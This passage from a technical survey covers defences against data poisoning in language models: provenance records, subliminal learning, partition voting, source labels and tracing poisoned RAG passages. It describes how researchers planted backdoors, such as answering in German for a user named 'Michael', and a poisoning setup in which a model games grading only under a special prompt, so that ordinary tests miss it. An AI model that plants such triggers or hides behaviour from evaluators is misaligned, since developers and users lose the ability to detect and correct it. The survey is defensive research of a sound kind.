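where *B* and *A* are two thin matrices, *r* here is their rank, which sets the size of the add-on, and α scales the change. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers did so in only 12.9% when the researchers removed the prompt it had trained with. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA. Other researchers have since observed it with full fine-tuning, although in most of those runs it faded as training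 continued.

Paraphrasing the data does not reliably remove the trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) had a teacher model paraphrase ordinary text and kept only the faithful paraphrases. A preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points in students trained on paraphrases of unrelated text, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted the preference.

### What a "generated by model X" label would have allowed

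Labelling every number sequence in the wolf experiment "generated by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct" would have been correct, but it would not have exposed the problem. The teacher was that ordinary model with an extra instruction in its system prompt, so harmless sequences from the same model would have had the same label, and a hash of the weights would have matched too. A record that included the system prompt would have revealed the preference. Dubiński and colleagues modified the teachers themselves, so a record for their experiments would also have needed to identify the modified version and its base model.

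If the record names the base model, a developer can refuse data from any model that shares a base with their own. That would have stopped the transfer of wolves, letter counting and French. It would also rule out the developer's own earlier models with the same base, which are often the easiest to use. The defence is also incomplete. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that poisoning with hidden traits can work regardless of which model writes the data and which model trains on it.

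A developer can also use the label to decide which model to test. *You Didn't Have to Say it Like That* suggests that tracking provenance and evaluating the generating model may still work where filtering content fails. Testing would probably find a teacher that mentions wolves in every conversation, but it could easily miss the French backdoor, because that teacher behaved normally unless a prompt contained a female name. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student sometimes picks up a related trait more strongly than the one its teacher had, so a developer who tests the teacher may then check the student for the wrong trait.

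It is sometimes possible to recover the hidden instruction from the data. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for the system prompt *s* that makes the teacher's responses most likely. If *x* is a request and *y* the response to it, they look for the *s* that minimises the average of

−log *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*).

They prove that, with unlimited and unfiltered data, the prompt the teacher received gives the lowest value. Their search program can only approximate this, but in 18 of 20 runs on number sequences it produced a prompt that named the right animal. A correct label helps because the proof assumes the developer is searching with the model that wrote the data.

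Using a method from earlier work, the same researchers also selected poison from Tulu 2.5, a public collection of preferences between answers, instead of having a model write it for the purpose. The selection alone made models sycophantic or misaligned, and the effect carried over to students with a different base model. Every example was a genuine item from a known dataset, so an accurate record of each item's origin would have raised no suspicion. Only a record of how somebody chose the subset could have done so. The search program did recover descriptions of the traits from this data.

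### Clean data that completes a backdoor

A developer who fine-tunes a small model on each supplier's data alone and tests the result can still miss poisoned data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned data with almost no effect by itself produced a backdoor once they added clean data.

Researchers told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number sequences in response to prompts from a user called Michael. A student model trained on these sequences never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean sequences, which Qwen3-8B had written without the German instruction for users with other names or no name. A new student trained on the combined data answered in German for 72.0% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others.

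The longer training does not explain this. A student trained only on the poisoned sequences for the same number of steps never used German, and with 20 times as many poisoned sequences the rate of German was at most 4.0%. When the researchers fixed the total at 30,000 sequences, the rate was zero when none were poisoned, 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, and zero when all were poisoned.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned data, the name Michael always appears together with a request for numbers, so the student can't tell which of the two goes with the hidden trait. It tends to link the trait to the number task, and the trait does not appear in ordinary conversation. The clean data contains the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the only explanation. They express this as a simple regression model, in which the share of the trait that appears when a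 prompt contains the trigger is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀)).

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants *a* and *c* reflect how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With *a* set to 50 and *c* to 1,500, *L* is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. The researchers chose the constants to illustrate the pattern, so the similarity between 0.76 and the measured 72.0% is not a test of the formula. The formula also does not explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean data.

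The effect does not require subliminal learning. In a second experiment, the poisoned examples answered a user called Michael with 208 American bird names from an 1838 book by Audubon that have since gone out of use. With 600 poisoned examples, Qwen3-8B answered Michael's unrelated questions like someone from the 19th century 8.1% of the time. With 20,000 clean examples added, whose answers were names from the same book that people still use, it did so 71.9% of the time. An accurate record of sources would have listed the same book for both sets.

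A third experiment involved a more serious trait, gaming the way work is graded. The poisoned examples showed the model doing this under a system prompt that told it to. Developers use such prompts to stop the behaviour from spreading to other situations. Trained on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of questions under that prompt, up from 4.3% before training. When the poisoned examples made up a fifth of the set and the rest were the model's own ordinary answers, the rate reached 15.7%. Under a normal prompt the rate stayed at about 4.5%, so a test without the special prompt would have shown nothing unusual.

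These results come mainly from two small models and from data that the researchers built to show the effect. The clean data usually has to resemble the poisoned data closely for the effect to appear. When the researchers replaced all the clean number sequences with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. Other experiments have mostly found that clean data weakens poison or makes no difference.

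Even so, the experiments reveal a problem with the opening section's calculation, in which *n* is the number of poisoned items an attack needs. For the German backdoor in Qwen3-8B, *n* was about 500 when the data included 100,000 clean sequences, but without clean sequences, even 100,000 poisoned ones hardly worked. The danger from one supplier's data can therefore depend on what the other suppliers provide.

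A developer could instead train on the full mixture, then repeat the training without each supplier's data in turn. Twenty suppliers would require 21 training runs, while testing every combination would take more than a million. Leaving out one supplier at a time might miss a backdoor that two suppliers both planted, and any such test can reveal a backdoor only if the test inputs include the trigger. Baracaldo's 2017 method would not help, because it relies on a loss of accuracy, which a good backdoor does not cause.

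The provenance label can even become the trigger. If every example from one model contains a tag with that model's name, the tag separates those examples from the rest just as "Michael" did. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such tags and templates before mixing data from different sources, though they have not tested this. The developer can keep the provenance record in a separate file, so that auditors can read it but the model does not train on it.

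Using several suppliers for the same task may also help. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes work by Narang and colleagues that combines the outputs of models trained on different datasets. If only a minority of the datasets carry a hidden trait, the combined output should not express it. The models trained on those datasets still learn the trait, and the method fails if most of the suppliers used the same teacher.

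### Proving which data a run used

A hospital may approve a fine-tuning set and hire an outside company to do the training. That company could add other examples, and the hospital would struggle to detect this from the finished model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* proposes a zero-knowledge proof that the company used only approved data.

Before training, the company publishes three hashes. One identifies the starting model, with weights θ₀. Another is the root of a Merkle tree of the dataset, in which each leaf covers an example together with its source, its licence and the program that processed it. The last covers a manifest of rules, including how to choose examples and how to update the weights. During training, the company produces a proof for every step, and a program combines these into one final proof. If the finished weights are θ_T, the final proof establishes that:

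There is a series of batches, all chosen from the committed dataset according to the rules, for which the declared updates turn θ₀ into θ_T within a stated rounding error.

The company can keep secret both the examples and which of them it used. If it adds an unapproved example, skips a step or changes the learning rate, it cannot produce a valid proof, provided the cryptography is sound.

The system is designed mainly for LoRA, because proving updates to all the weights would take far more computation. In tests with up to 200,000 instruction-response pairs, a proof for one training step took 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16. With batches of 64, one pass through 200,000 pairs takes 3,125 steps, so the proofs would take about 15 hours at rank 8 if the company ran them one after another. The final proof was 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop could check it in 0.18 seconds. The approximations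 needed for the proofs raised perplexity by 2% to 3%.

These overheads would be acceptable for many medical or legal uses, but the paper does not give the name or size of the model it fine-tuned, so it is hard to know which models they apply to. They are also surprisingly low compared with the 46 seconds needed to prove one nanoGPT run, since a training step takes much more computation than a single run of the same model.

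The proof shows that the company trained on the approved data, but not that the hospital should have approved it. If a contractor's answer with the 50-milligram dose is in the dataset when the hospital approves it, the company can train on that answer and still produce a valid proof. The paper's list of possible attacks covers a dishonest trainer in detail, but not a dishonest supplier whose data has already passed review. The source named in each leaf may also be wrong. The starting model's hash identifies its weights, but they could already contain a backdoor from pretraining.

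Quotas offer some protection against a bad supplier. The system can prove that a run stayed within limits, such as 600 medical examples in each pass through the data, and a developer could set similar limits for each supplier. But a 0.1% limit on a dataset of 200,000 examples still allows 200 from one supplier, twice as many as the attack on instruction tuning needed.

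## Training on source labels: giving weaker sources less influence

The simplest way to reduce a doubtful source's influence without excluding it is to sample it less often. If a developer samples the source at a tenth of the usual rate, an attacker who relies on it needs about 2,500 documents to get 250 into training. The proposal by Graf and colleagues to down-weight pages with open comment forms works this way, and trust-weighted ranking does something similar in retrieval. But the developer has to guess in advance how much to doubt each source, and most research on this subject looks for a way to avoid that guess.

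### Training with and without each source

The 2017 method by Baracaldo and colleagues measures what each source does to the model. It needs a small set of trusted examples and a record of where every other example came from. For each source in turn, it works as follows:

1. Train one model on all the untrusted data, and another on the same data without this source.
2. Test both models on the trusted examples.
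3. If the model trained without the source is more accurate, drop the source before testing the next one.

Suppose clinics A, B and C each supply 1,000 patient messages labelled "urgent" or "routine", and a hospital trains a model on them to sort new messages. Hospital staff have checked the labels on another 500 messages. The model trained on all three clinics' data sorts 82% of these correctly. When the hospital retrains it without A's data, accuracy falls to 80%, and without B's it falls to 79%, so the hospital keeps both clinics. Without C's data, accuracy rises to 91%, so the hospital drops C. The older RONI method tests examples individually, so it would have needed thousands of training runs.

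Suppose that C labels its messages correctly, except that it marks urgent messages as routine if they contain a certain odd phrase. None of the 500 trusted messages contains the phrase. The model trained on all three clinics' data gets 92%, and without C it gets 90% because it has less data to learn from, so C looks useful and the method keeps it. Most backdoors would pass this test because the trusted data wouldn't contain their triggers. Baracaldo and colleagues did not set out to catch backdoors, and the attacker in their paper wants to make the model useless by lowering its overall accuracy.

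The defence had mixed results even against that attacker. In a simulated network of devices, compromised devices sent only poison. With 10 data points per device and a fifth of the devices compromised, the defence raised accuracy from 50.1% to 75.4%, while removing all the poison and nothing else would have given 90.5%. With 50 data points per device and a tenth of the devices compromised, the defence lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 83.4%, presumably because it dropped honest devices. The defence also needed enough trusted data. In one test with 1,000 training points, it did not help until it had at least 120 trusted ones.

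A second version of the method works without trusted data. It splits each source's data evenly between a training set and a test set. To evaluate a source, it removes that source's data from both sets. In a small simulation, removing the poison from the training set alone lowered the measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the test set still contained poisoned examples and the cleaned model's correct answers to them counted as errors. Removing the source from the test set as well raised accuracy to 93%. Without a provenance record, the developer would not know which test examples to remove.

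Both versions assume that sources act independently. If B and C supply the same poison, removing either one leaves the other's copy in the training data, so accuracy may hardly change and both may stay.

### Separate models and a vote

Partition defences limit the effect of bad data without trying to identify it. They split the training data into parts, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' predictions by vote, so a small amount of poison can corrupt only a few votes.

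Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, use a hash function to assign each training example to one of *k* parts. The assignment depends only on the example itself, so an attacker who adds an example cannot push others into different parts. Let *v*₁ be the number of votes for the winning answer and *v*₂ the number for the runner-up. Adding or removing one example affects one model, which at worst moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up and closes the gap by two. The answer therefore cannot change as long as the attacker adds or removes no more than

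⌊(*v*₁ − *v*₂) / 2⌋

examples, where the brackets mean rounding down. If ties go to the runner-up, the gap counts as one vote smaller. Altering an example counts as two changes, because it removes the old version and adds a new one.

Suppose 100 models answer the question about the hospital's drug, and 70 say 5 milligrams while 30 say 50. An attacker who adds 19 examples can shift the vote to 51 against 49 at most, so the answer is still 5 milligrams. With 20 examples, the attacker might force a tie.

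This guarantee holds for any poison, however well disguised. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger does not already fool models trained on clean data. But the guarantee applies to each input separately, and a developer who does not know the trigger cannot check the size of the gap when the trigger is present.

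The size of the guarantee depends on how well a model can learn from a small part of the data. On MNIST, an easy dataset of 60,000 handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answer for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or removed training images. On CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, they could guarantee this against only nine.

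Later methods improve on these figures. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example to train several models, following a fixed plan. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the models learn as efficiently as possible from little data, though this depends on an unproved conjecture. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, drop the assumption that one bad example is always enough to change a model's prediction. They calculate how many changed labels each model can withstand and add up the results. On CIFAR-10, splitting the data into 10 parts with this method gave a median guarantee up to 26.5% larger than splitting it into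 1,000 parts under the old assumption. The method covers only changed labels, and the main results are for idealised, infinitely wide networks.

### Counting bad sources instead of bad documents

A guarantee against nine bad examples offers little protection if one contractor can submit a thousand. The hash function would scatter the contractor's examples over all the parts, so every model could be poisoned. The developer can prevent this by hashing the name of the source instead of the example, which puts all of a source's data in the same part. The formula then uses the number of corrupted sources, regardless of how much data each one supplies.

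Suppose each of 20 suppliers' data trains a separate model, and 14 models output 5 milligrams while 6 output 50. The gap is 8 votes, and each corrupted supplier can narrow it by two, so the answer is safe against three corrupted suppliers, or four if ties go to the right answer. Keeping suppliers separate also helps against the backdoors that Clarke and colleagues completed by adding clean data, because no model trains on one supplier's clean data together with another's poison.

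In *FLCert*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to federated learning, in which many devices or organisations train a shared model without handing over their data. They divided 1,000 simulated participants into 500 groups by hashing their user IDs and trained a model for each group. With 100 malicious participants, the models' vote was guaranteed to classify at least 81% of MNIST test images correctly, whatever those participants did.

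The guarantee again relies on the origin premise, here that participants cannot change their IDs after registering. It also assumes that an attacker cannot cheaply register more IDs. Cao and colleagues mention an attacker who simulates many smartphones on one powerful computer, and an attacker can also cheaply register many web domains. As in retrieval, all the unverified sources could share one vote, but that vote would currently cover almost all of a web corpus.

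Theory also supports keeping sources separate. Earlier work showed that if an attacker can corrupt a fixed share α of a single dataset, no learning method can reliably get its error rate below 2α, even with unlimited data. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) proves that this limit disappears if the data comes from separate sources and the attacker controls fewer than half of them. The error can then approach the best possible as each source supplies more data. The paper also proves that merging the sources before applying a robust training method loses this guarantee, so the source labels contain information that the learner cannot recover from the examples alone.

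The proof assumes that honest sources all supply the same kind of data, but real suppliers specialise. If only one of the 20 suppliers covers the hospital's drug, the other 19 models have no basis for predicting the dose, yet each of their votes counts as much as that of the one model trained on that drug. The theorem also concerns average error, so a backdoor with a rare trigger could survive even if the theorem holds. *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2019) weights the sources instead of separating them. Its method uses a small trusted dataset for comparison and still worked when more than half of the data was corrupted.

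### Why this is expensive for language models

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, applied partition defences to language models. They split 50,000 examples of software agents choosing tools into 500 parts of 100, without regard to source, and fine-tuned a copy of a model with about a billion parameters on each part. The copies then voted on which tool to use. In the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to change the result of the vote. The voted choice was correct 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

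Running 500 models in turn on one GPU took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3. Running them in parallel would bring the time back down but would need far more hardware.

Longer answers are harder to protect because the models have to vote on every token, and one changed token can alter everything after it. When Ghitu and Wicker divided a set of human preferences between answers into 20 parts, the basic method guaranteed on average about the first six tokens of an answer against one bad example, and half a token or less against nine. A stronger voting rule raised the average for one bad example to about eight tokens.

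They also tested the defence against a real attack, which is rare in this field. The attack poisoned 10% of the preference data to make a model bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla. This was far more poison than the guarantee covered, but the vote still reduced the attack's success rate in every test. In the worst case, the rate fell from 48.9% for a single model to 5.7% for the vote.

Splitting the data also leaves fewer poisoned documents in each part. Scattering 250 of them over 20 parts would give each model about 12, which is too few if Souly and colleagues are right that a pretraining backdoor needs a nearly constant number of documents. Their attack failed with 100. To plant the backdoor in 11 of the 20 models, at 250 documents each, an attacker would need 2,750, even if they could choose which part each document went to.

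Partitioning would have severe drawbacks in pretraining, however. By the common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, a corpus of 260 billion tokens is enough for a model with 13 billion parameters, while each of 20 equal parts would be enough for one with 650 million. Twenty of the smaller models voting together would not match the single large one, and every answer would require running all of them. Partitioning is more realistic for fine-tuning, especially when the output is a choice from a short list.

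### Putting the source in the training text

An approach that takes less compute is to train one model on all the documents, with a label before each one that gives its source, such as the name of the website. The model learns during training which labels matter. Researchers call this metadata conditioning.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested how well a label protects useful knowledge from junk. They trained small models on invented biographies. An eighth of the tokens came from useful biographies, whose subjects appeared about 100 times each. The rest came from junk biographies of 100 million other people, who appeared too rarely for the models to learn anything about them. The junk cut the amount of useful knowledge that the models stored by up to a factor of 20. When the researchers put a special token before every useful biography, without telling the models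 what it meant, the loss was only a factor of two. With 300 appearances per person instead of 100, the token removed the loss completely.

The junk in this experiment never contradicted the useful biographies, whereas a false dose directly contradicts the true one. An attacker would also repeat the false dose. When the junk described just 1,000 people over and over, it did not reduce the model's useful knowledge at all. But a model can learn such repeated text very well, which is what an attacker wants.

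Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, did include false statements. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings and fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages:

1. The model trained on definitions, such as "xyz is Cleopatra", and on questions and answers about the same people, such as what xyz did (queen). Each definition began with one of two random tags. Definitions with the first tag agreed with the answers, and definitions with the second contradicted them.
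2. The model trained on definitions of new people, with the same two tags but no questions or answers. All of these definitions were correct.

Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new people better if their definitions had the reliable tag, although nothing in the second stage rewarded it for learning more from one source than the other. The difference was small but statistically significant. It became noticeable at about a billion parameters and grew with model size.

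*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) used real web pages. Each document was preceded by its site's domain name for the first 90% of training, but not for the last 10%. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten standard tests. A model trained without domain names averaged 55.7 with the same data and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. Replacing each domain name with a random string worked just as well, so the benefit came from marking which documents belonged together, not from the meaning of the names.

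Developers have started using such labels in large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model whose pretraining documents each began with a line giving the document's type, language, subject area and source. The stated reason is that labels make training more efficient.

None of these four works included an attacker. Allen-Zhu and Li studied useless data, Krasheninnikov and colleagues studied a source that was consistently wrong, and the other two studied ordinary training data. No one seems to have published an experiment that plants a backdoor in data labelled as coming from a doubtful source and measures whether the label weakens the backdoor.

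### Poison under a trusted label

The experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggests that labels might help an attacker who writes under a good one. In one variation, definitions with the reliable tag were true for 95% of people, and definitions with the unreliable tag were false for 95%. The model took in false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one, even though the training answers contradicted the false definitions. If this carries over to real data, a hospital's good record would make an insider's false dose more convincing to the model than it would be without labels.

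A developer also cannot assume that a model will give less weight to an unfamiliar source. In another test, the model took in definitions with a new tag better than those with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this, and it did not happen when they combined the two training stages.

A label with the site's domain name would apply to a stranger's comment on a hospital's page as well as to the hospital's own text. More specific labels may not reduce performance. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, full page addresses worked about as well as domain names, with an average score of 56.8. However, even a full address does not distinguish a comment from the article above it.

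An attacker can also copy a label. If the training format puts "URL: en.wikipedia.org" before Wikipedia articles, anyone can begin a web page with the same words. The developer's true label would still come first, but the model might give some weight to the second one. The result with random strings suggests that developers could solve this by using secret strings as labels, so that an attacker does not know what to copy.

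Some models defer more to a source when the prompt says it is reliable. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions along with a wrong answer from a source that the prompt described as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Gemma followed the wrong answer in 1.3% of cases when the stated accuracy was 20%, and in 58.6% when it was 90%. Claude's rates were 2.6% and 20.3%, while GPT-5.4's changed little. The paper notes that following a source with a 90% record can be sensible. The danger is that the models could not check the stated accuracy, which was only text in the prompt.

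Even an accurate record of a source's overall reliability can mislead. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) discusses a benchmark by Ashkinaze and colleagues, who name this as a core limitation of rating whole sources because credibility depends on the claim. A news site may be excellent on politics and careless about drug doses. A model could in principle learn this difference from source labels, but only if its training data contained enough checkable statements by that site about drugs.

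### Questions without a label

People do not put a website's name before their questions to a chatbot, and many of those questions are short. When Gao and colleagues kept the labels throughout training and then tested the model without them, its average score was 50.3, compared with 55.7 for the ordinary model. Their method leaves labels out of the final 10% of training to prevent this. Using artificial languages, Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2025) found in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* that models trained with labels were worse at identifying the type of text from a short unlabelled prompt, though they caught up when the prompt was longer.

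Any poison in the unlabelled stage would also reach the model with no sign of its source. In the main experiment by Gao and colleagues, this stage contained 16 billion tokens of ordinary web text. A developer could limit it to documents from vetted sources, which would be much easier than vetting the entire corpus. However, Hu and colleagues found that a backdoor could survive three later stages of clean training, so a clean final stage might not remove what the model had learned before.

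The operator could instead add a trusted label to every question. The models trained by Gao and colleagues still responded to labels after the unlabelled stage. When they took a test of common knowledge without worked examples, they scored 7.3 percentage points higher with a trivia site's address before each question than with the address of the message board 4chan. An invented address, factquizmaster.com, also helped on a similar test. Putting Wikipedia's address first made the models much less likely to produce toxic text.

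However, the label of a poisoned source might act as a trigger for the poisoned behaviour, like the tags that Clarke and colleagues suggest removing. If a model has learned a false dose only from pages labelled as a certain forum, it might give the right dose in every ordinary test and the false one when a prompt mentions the forum. A developer who trains with labels should therefore repeat the safety tests with the labels of the least trusted sources in the prompt. This is easier than searching for an unknown trigger, because the developer has a list of the labels.

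## Recovery: finding and removing what a bad source supplied

When a chatbot tells a patient to start the hospital's drug at 50 milligrams a day, the operator needs to know which data caused the answer and what else came from the same source. A provenance record lets the operator list everything from a given source. It helps with the cause only after somebody has identified the responsible passage or training example, because it shows where data came from, not how the data affected an answer.

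### Tracing and revoking passages in an index

Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026), in *RAGtrap*, describe a system that prepares a retrieval index for such an incident. As each passage enters the index, the system stores a signed record with the passage's address, the name of its supplier, its SHA-256 hash and the time. It also keeps two lookup tables:

- One lists the records for each hash, so an operator with a suspect passage can find its supplier.
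- The other lists the passages from each supplier, so the operator can delete them all and refuse anything more from that supplier.

In tests with passages from the PoisonedRAG attack, looking up a suspect passage took 79 microseconds. Deleting 100 passages from an index of 4.4 million took 43 microseconds, compared with 208 milliseconds when the program had to search the whole index for them. The test program kept everything in memory, so a real database would be slower. An operator with a few incidents a year can easily wait 208 milliseconds, so the time saved hardly matters.

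Source records can help an operator remove planted passages without deleting harmless ones. Without those records, an operator might delete every document that contained a planted passage. In a set of 206 documents with three planted passages each, this removed 1,290 passages, of which 52% were harmless. Deleting by source removed only the 618 planted passages, but this was because the researchers had given all the planted passages one supplier name and the clean ones other names. A real attacker could use several names, and a real source may have supplied good passages as well as bad ones.

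For example, if someone takes over a medical website in June, its passages from May are probably fine. RAGtrap would delete the passages from before and after the takeover, but it records when each one was entered, so an operator could delete only the later ones. The stranger's comment is harder to remove on its own, because if the record names only the hospital, revoking that source would also delete everything the hospital wrote.

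A hash lookup also needs the exact text that entered the index. Kapelinski and Kreutz could trace 99% of the planted passages when they rewrote none, 69% when they rewrote 30% of them before the lookup, and 50% when they rewrote half. These figures mostly reflect how many passages they rewrote, because every rewritten passage fails the lookup. An operator can avoid the problem by logging the identifier of each passage used in an answer and reading the passage from the index instead of copying it from a chat log.

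The 1% of passages that failed without any rewriting had identical copies under another supplier's name. RAGtrap names no source in such cases. An attacker could exploit this by publishing the same poisoned text on two websites, so it would be safer to show the operator both names.

RAGtrap assumes that the operator is honest and the signing key is safe. It also relies on the surrounding software to delete embeddings and cached answers. If the chatbot has cached the answer with the wrong dose, patients may keep getting it after the passage is gone. RAGtrap does not detect poison, so recovery can't begin until a person or another program notices a problem.

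### Finding the passage responsible

It is possible to search for the cause without any provenance. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, propose a method called RAGOrigin, which needs the question, the wrong answer and access to the index. It works as follows:

1. Rank the passages by similarity to the question and give them to the model in groups of five, starting from the top. Stop when only half of the groups so far have produced the wrong answer. If the top five passages lead to 50 milligrams and the next five do not, there are ten suspects.
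2. Give each suspect three scores: its similarity to the question, how well it helps a small language model predict the question, and how well it helps that model predict the wrong answer.
3. Put the scores on a common scale, average them, and divide the suspects into two clusters. The cluster with the higher average is the suspected poison.

In tests with nine attacks on two collections of questions, RAGOrigin classified 97% to 100% of suspect passages correctly. Deleting the passages it flagged reduced the attacks' success rates from at least 69% to at most 1%. Each investigation took about two seconds on a machine with eight GPUs and cost at most $0.0004 in model fees. Kapelinski and Kreutz also ran RAGOrigin with a different small model. It found nearly all the planted passages and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones.

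An earlier method, RAGForensics, uses a language model to judge whether each passage is poisoned. It did well against attacks that plant a false answer, but it missed 54% to 87% of the planted passages in four attacks designed to make a chatbot refuse to answer. Zhang and colleagues explain that instructions in those passages also misled the model judging them.

RAGOrigin relies on users to report wrong answers honestly. An attacker could report the correct dose as an error, and the method would then presumably flag the passages that support it. If the operator deletes flagged passages automatically, the false report would remove correct information.

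RAGOrigin also flags whole passages, which is too coarse if a passage contains both the hospital's advice and a stranger's sentence. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, lists several methods that trace an answer to particular segments of the prompt. A recent method from Cui and Liu's *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) can narrow the search to a few words. Their program saves the full prompt behind every answer. After a complaint, it usually begins by masking the wrong answer where it appears in the passages. If that does not work, it reruns the question with one passage masked at a time and picks the passage whose absence most weakens the wrong answer. It then does the same with sentences from that passage, and finally with phrases.

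A full round tests at most 5 passages, 5 sentences and 12 phrases, then takes a few more steps to shorten the result. At about 1.3 seconds per answer, as in the RAGOrigin tests, that would take roughly half a minute. Cui and Liu measured the overlap between the marked text and the planted text with an F1 score, where 1 is an exact match. Average scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on MS MARCO, depending on the attack.

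RAGOrigin and the program by Cui and Liu both start from a suspicious answer. TRACE looks for poison before the model answers, as described in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It measures which words in the retrieved passages influence the model most, and raises an alarm if the same influential words recur across several passages. At a sensitive setting, it detected more than 90% of PoisonedRAG attacks in nearly all tests, took 1 to 9 seconds per question, and often revealed the attacker's intended answer.

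At a more balanced setting, TRACE raised false alarms on 13% of ordinary questions. The rate was 39% in a small test where several unpoisoned passages supported the same answer, a case GuardRAG also handles poorly. TRACE therefore seems better suited to selecting cases for investigation than to deleting passages by itself.

### Combining attribution with source records

Attribution from content finds the passages behind one wrong answer. Source records also identify other passages from the same source, including those that target questions nobody has asked yet. In the PoisonedRAG data that Kapelinski and Kreutz used, 500 planted passages target 100 questions. After a complaint about one question, RAGOrigin can find the five passages that target it, but the other 495 stay in the index. If all 500 came from one supplier, RAGtrap's source table lists them immediately.

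Records can also prevent mistaken deletions. If RAGOrigin flags a passage that the hospital's chief pharmacist signed, staff should check the dose before deleting anything.

To use both methods, an operator needs to log which passages went into each answer. After a complaint, the operator can find the responsible passage with RAGOrigin or Cui and Liu's program, look up the supplier, and read some of the supplier's other passages before deciding what to delete. The operator can also use the log to find earlier answers that used those passages, so that the hospital can contact the patients who received those answers.

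### Why deleting training data does not delete its effect

A trained model is harder to repair because the poison has already changed its weights. Let θₜ be the weights before training step *t*, *B*ₜ the batch of examples used in that step, and η the step size. A basic training step is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η × *g*(*B*ₜ, θₜ),

where *g*, the gradient, is the direction in which the model's error on the batch rises fastest. If *B*ₜ contained a poisoned document, deleting that document from storage leaves the weights as they are. The developer could in principle save the change made at every step and later subtract the one from step *t*. But every later gradient depended on weights that the poisoned document had already altered, and subtracting one step does not undo those later effects.

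### Tracing an answer to training data

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds phrases from a chatbot's answer in the chatbot's training data. It searches the full training data of the open model OLMo, which contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Its index sorts every position in the data by the text that follows it, so the tool can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. Tracing an answer takes 4.5 seconds on average. For most pretraining documents, the tool also shows the original web address, which an investigator can use to find other documents from the same site.

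Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document is not necessarily the cause of an answer. "The starting dose is 50 milligrams a day" may be correct for many other drugs, so it could match accurate documents about them. When a phrase has more than ten matches, the tool shows only ten, chosen at random. The model may also have learned the false dose from a page that worded it differently. In subliminal learning, a search for the trait would find nothing, because the trait never appears in the text.

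Influence functions try to estimate the cause itself. If a developer removed training example *z* and retrained, the model's error on a given output would rise by approximately

(1/*N*) × ∇*L*(output)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*),

where *N* is the number of training examples, ∇*L* is the gradient of the error, and *H* is a matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. A large positive value means that *z* made the output more likely. *H* has one row and one column per parameter, so for a model with 13 billion parameters it would have about 1.7 × 10²⁰ entries. Approximations exist, and *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence functions to trace poison and then unlearn it. But Liu and colleagues consider influence functions intractable for trillions of training tokens. Provenance could reduce the work by limiting the calculation to documents from a suspect source.

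Shan and colleagues published an older method, *Poison Forensics*, in 2022. According to Kapelinski and Kreutz, it repeatedly clusters the training examples and uses unlearning to rule out harmless ones until only those responsible for the attack remain. A developer with source records could start by grouping the data by supplier, much as Baracaldo and colleagues did when they retrained a model without each source in turn.

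### Whether unlearning removes planted behaviour

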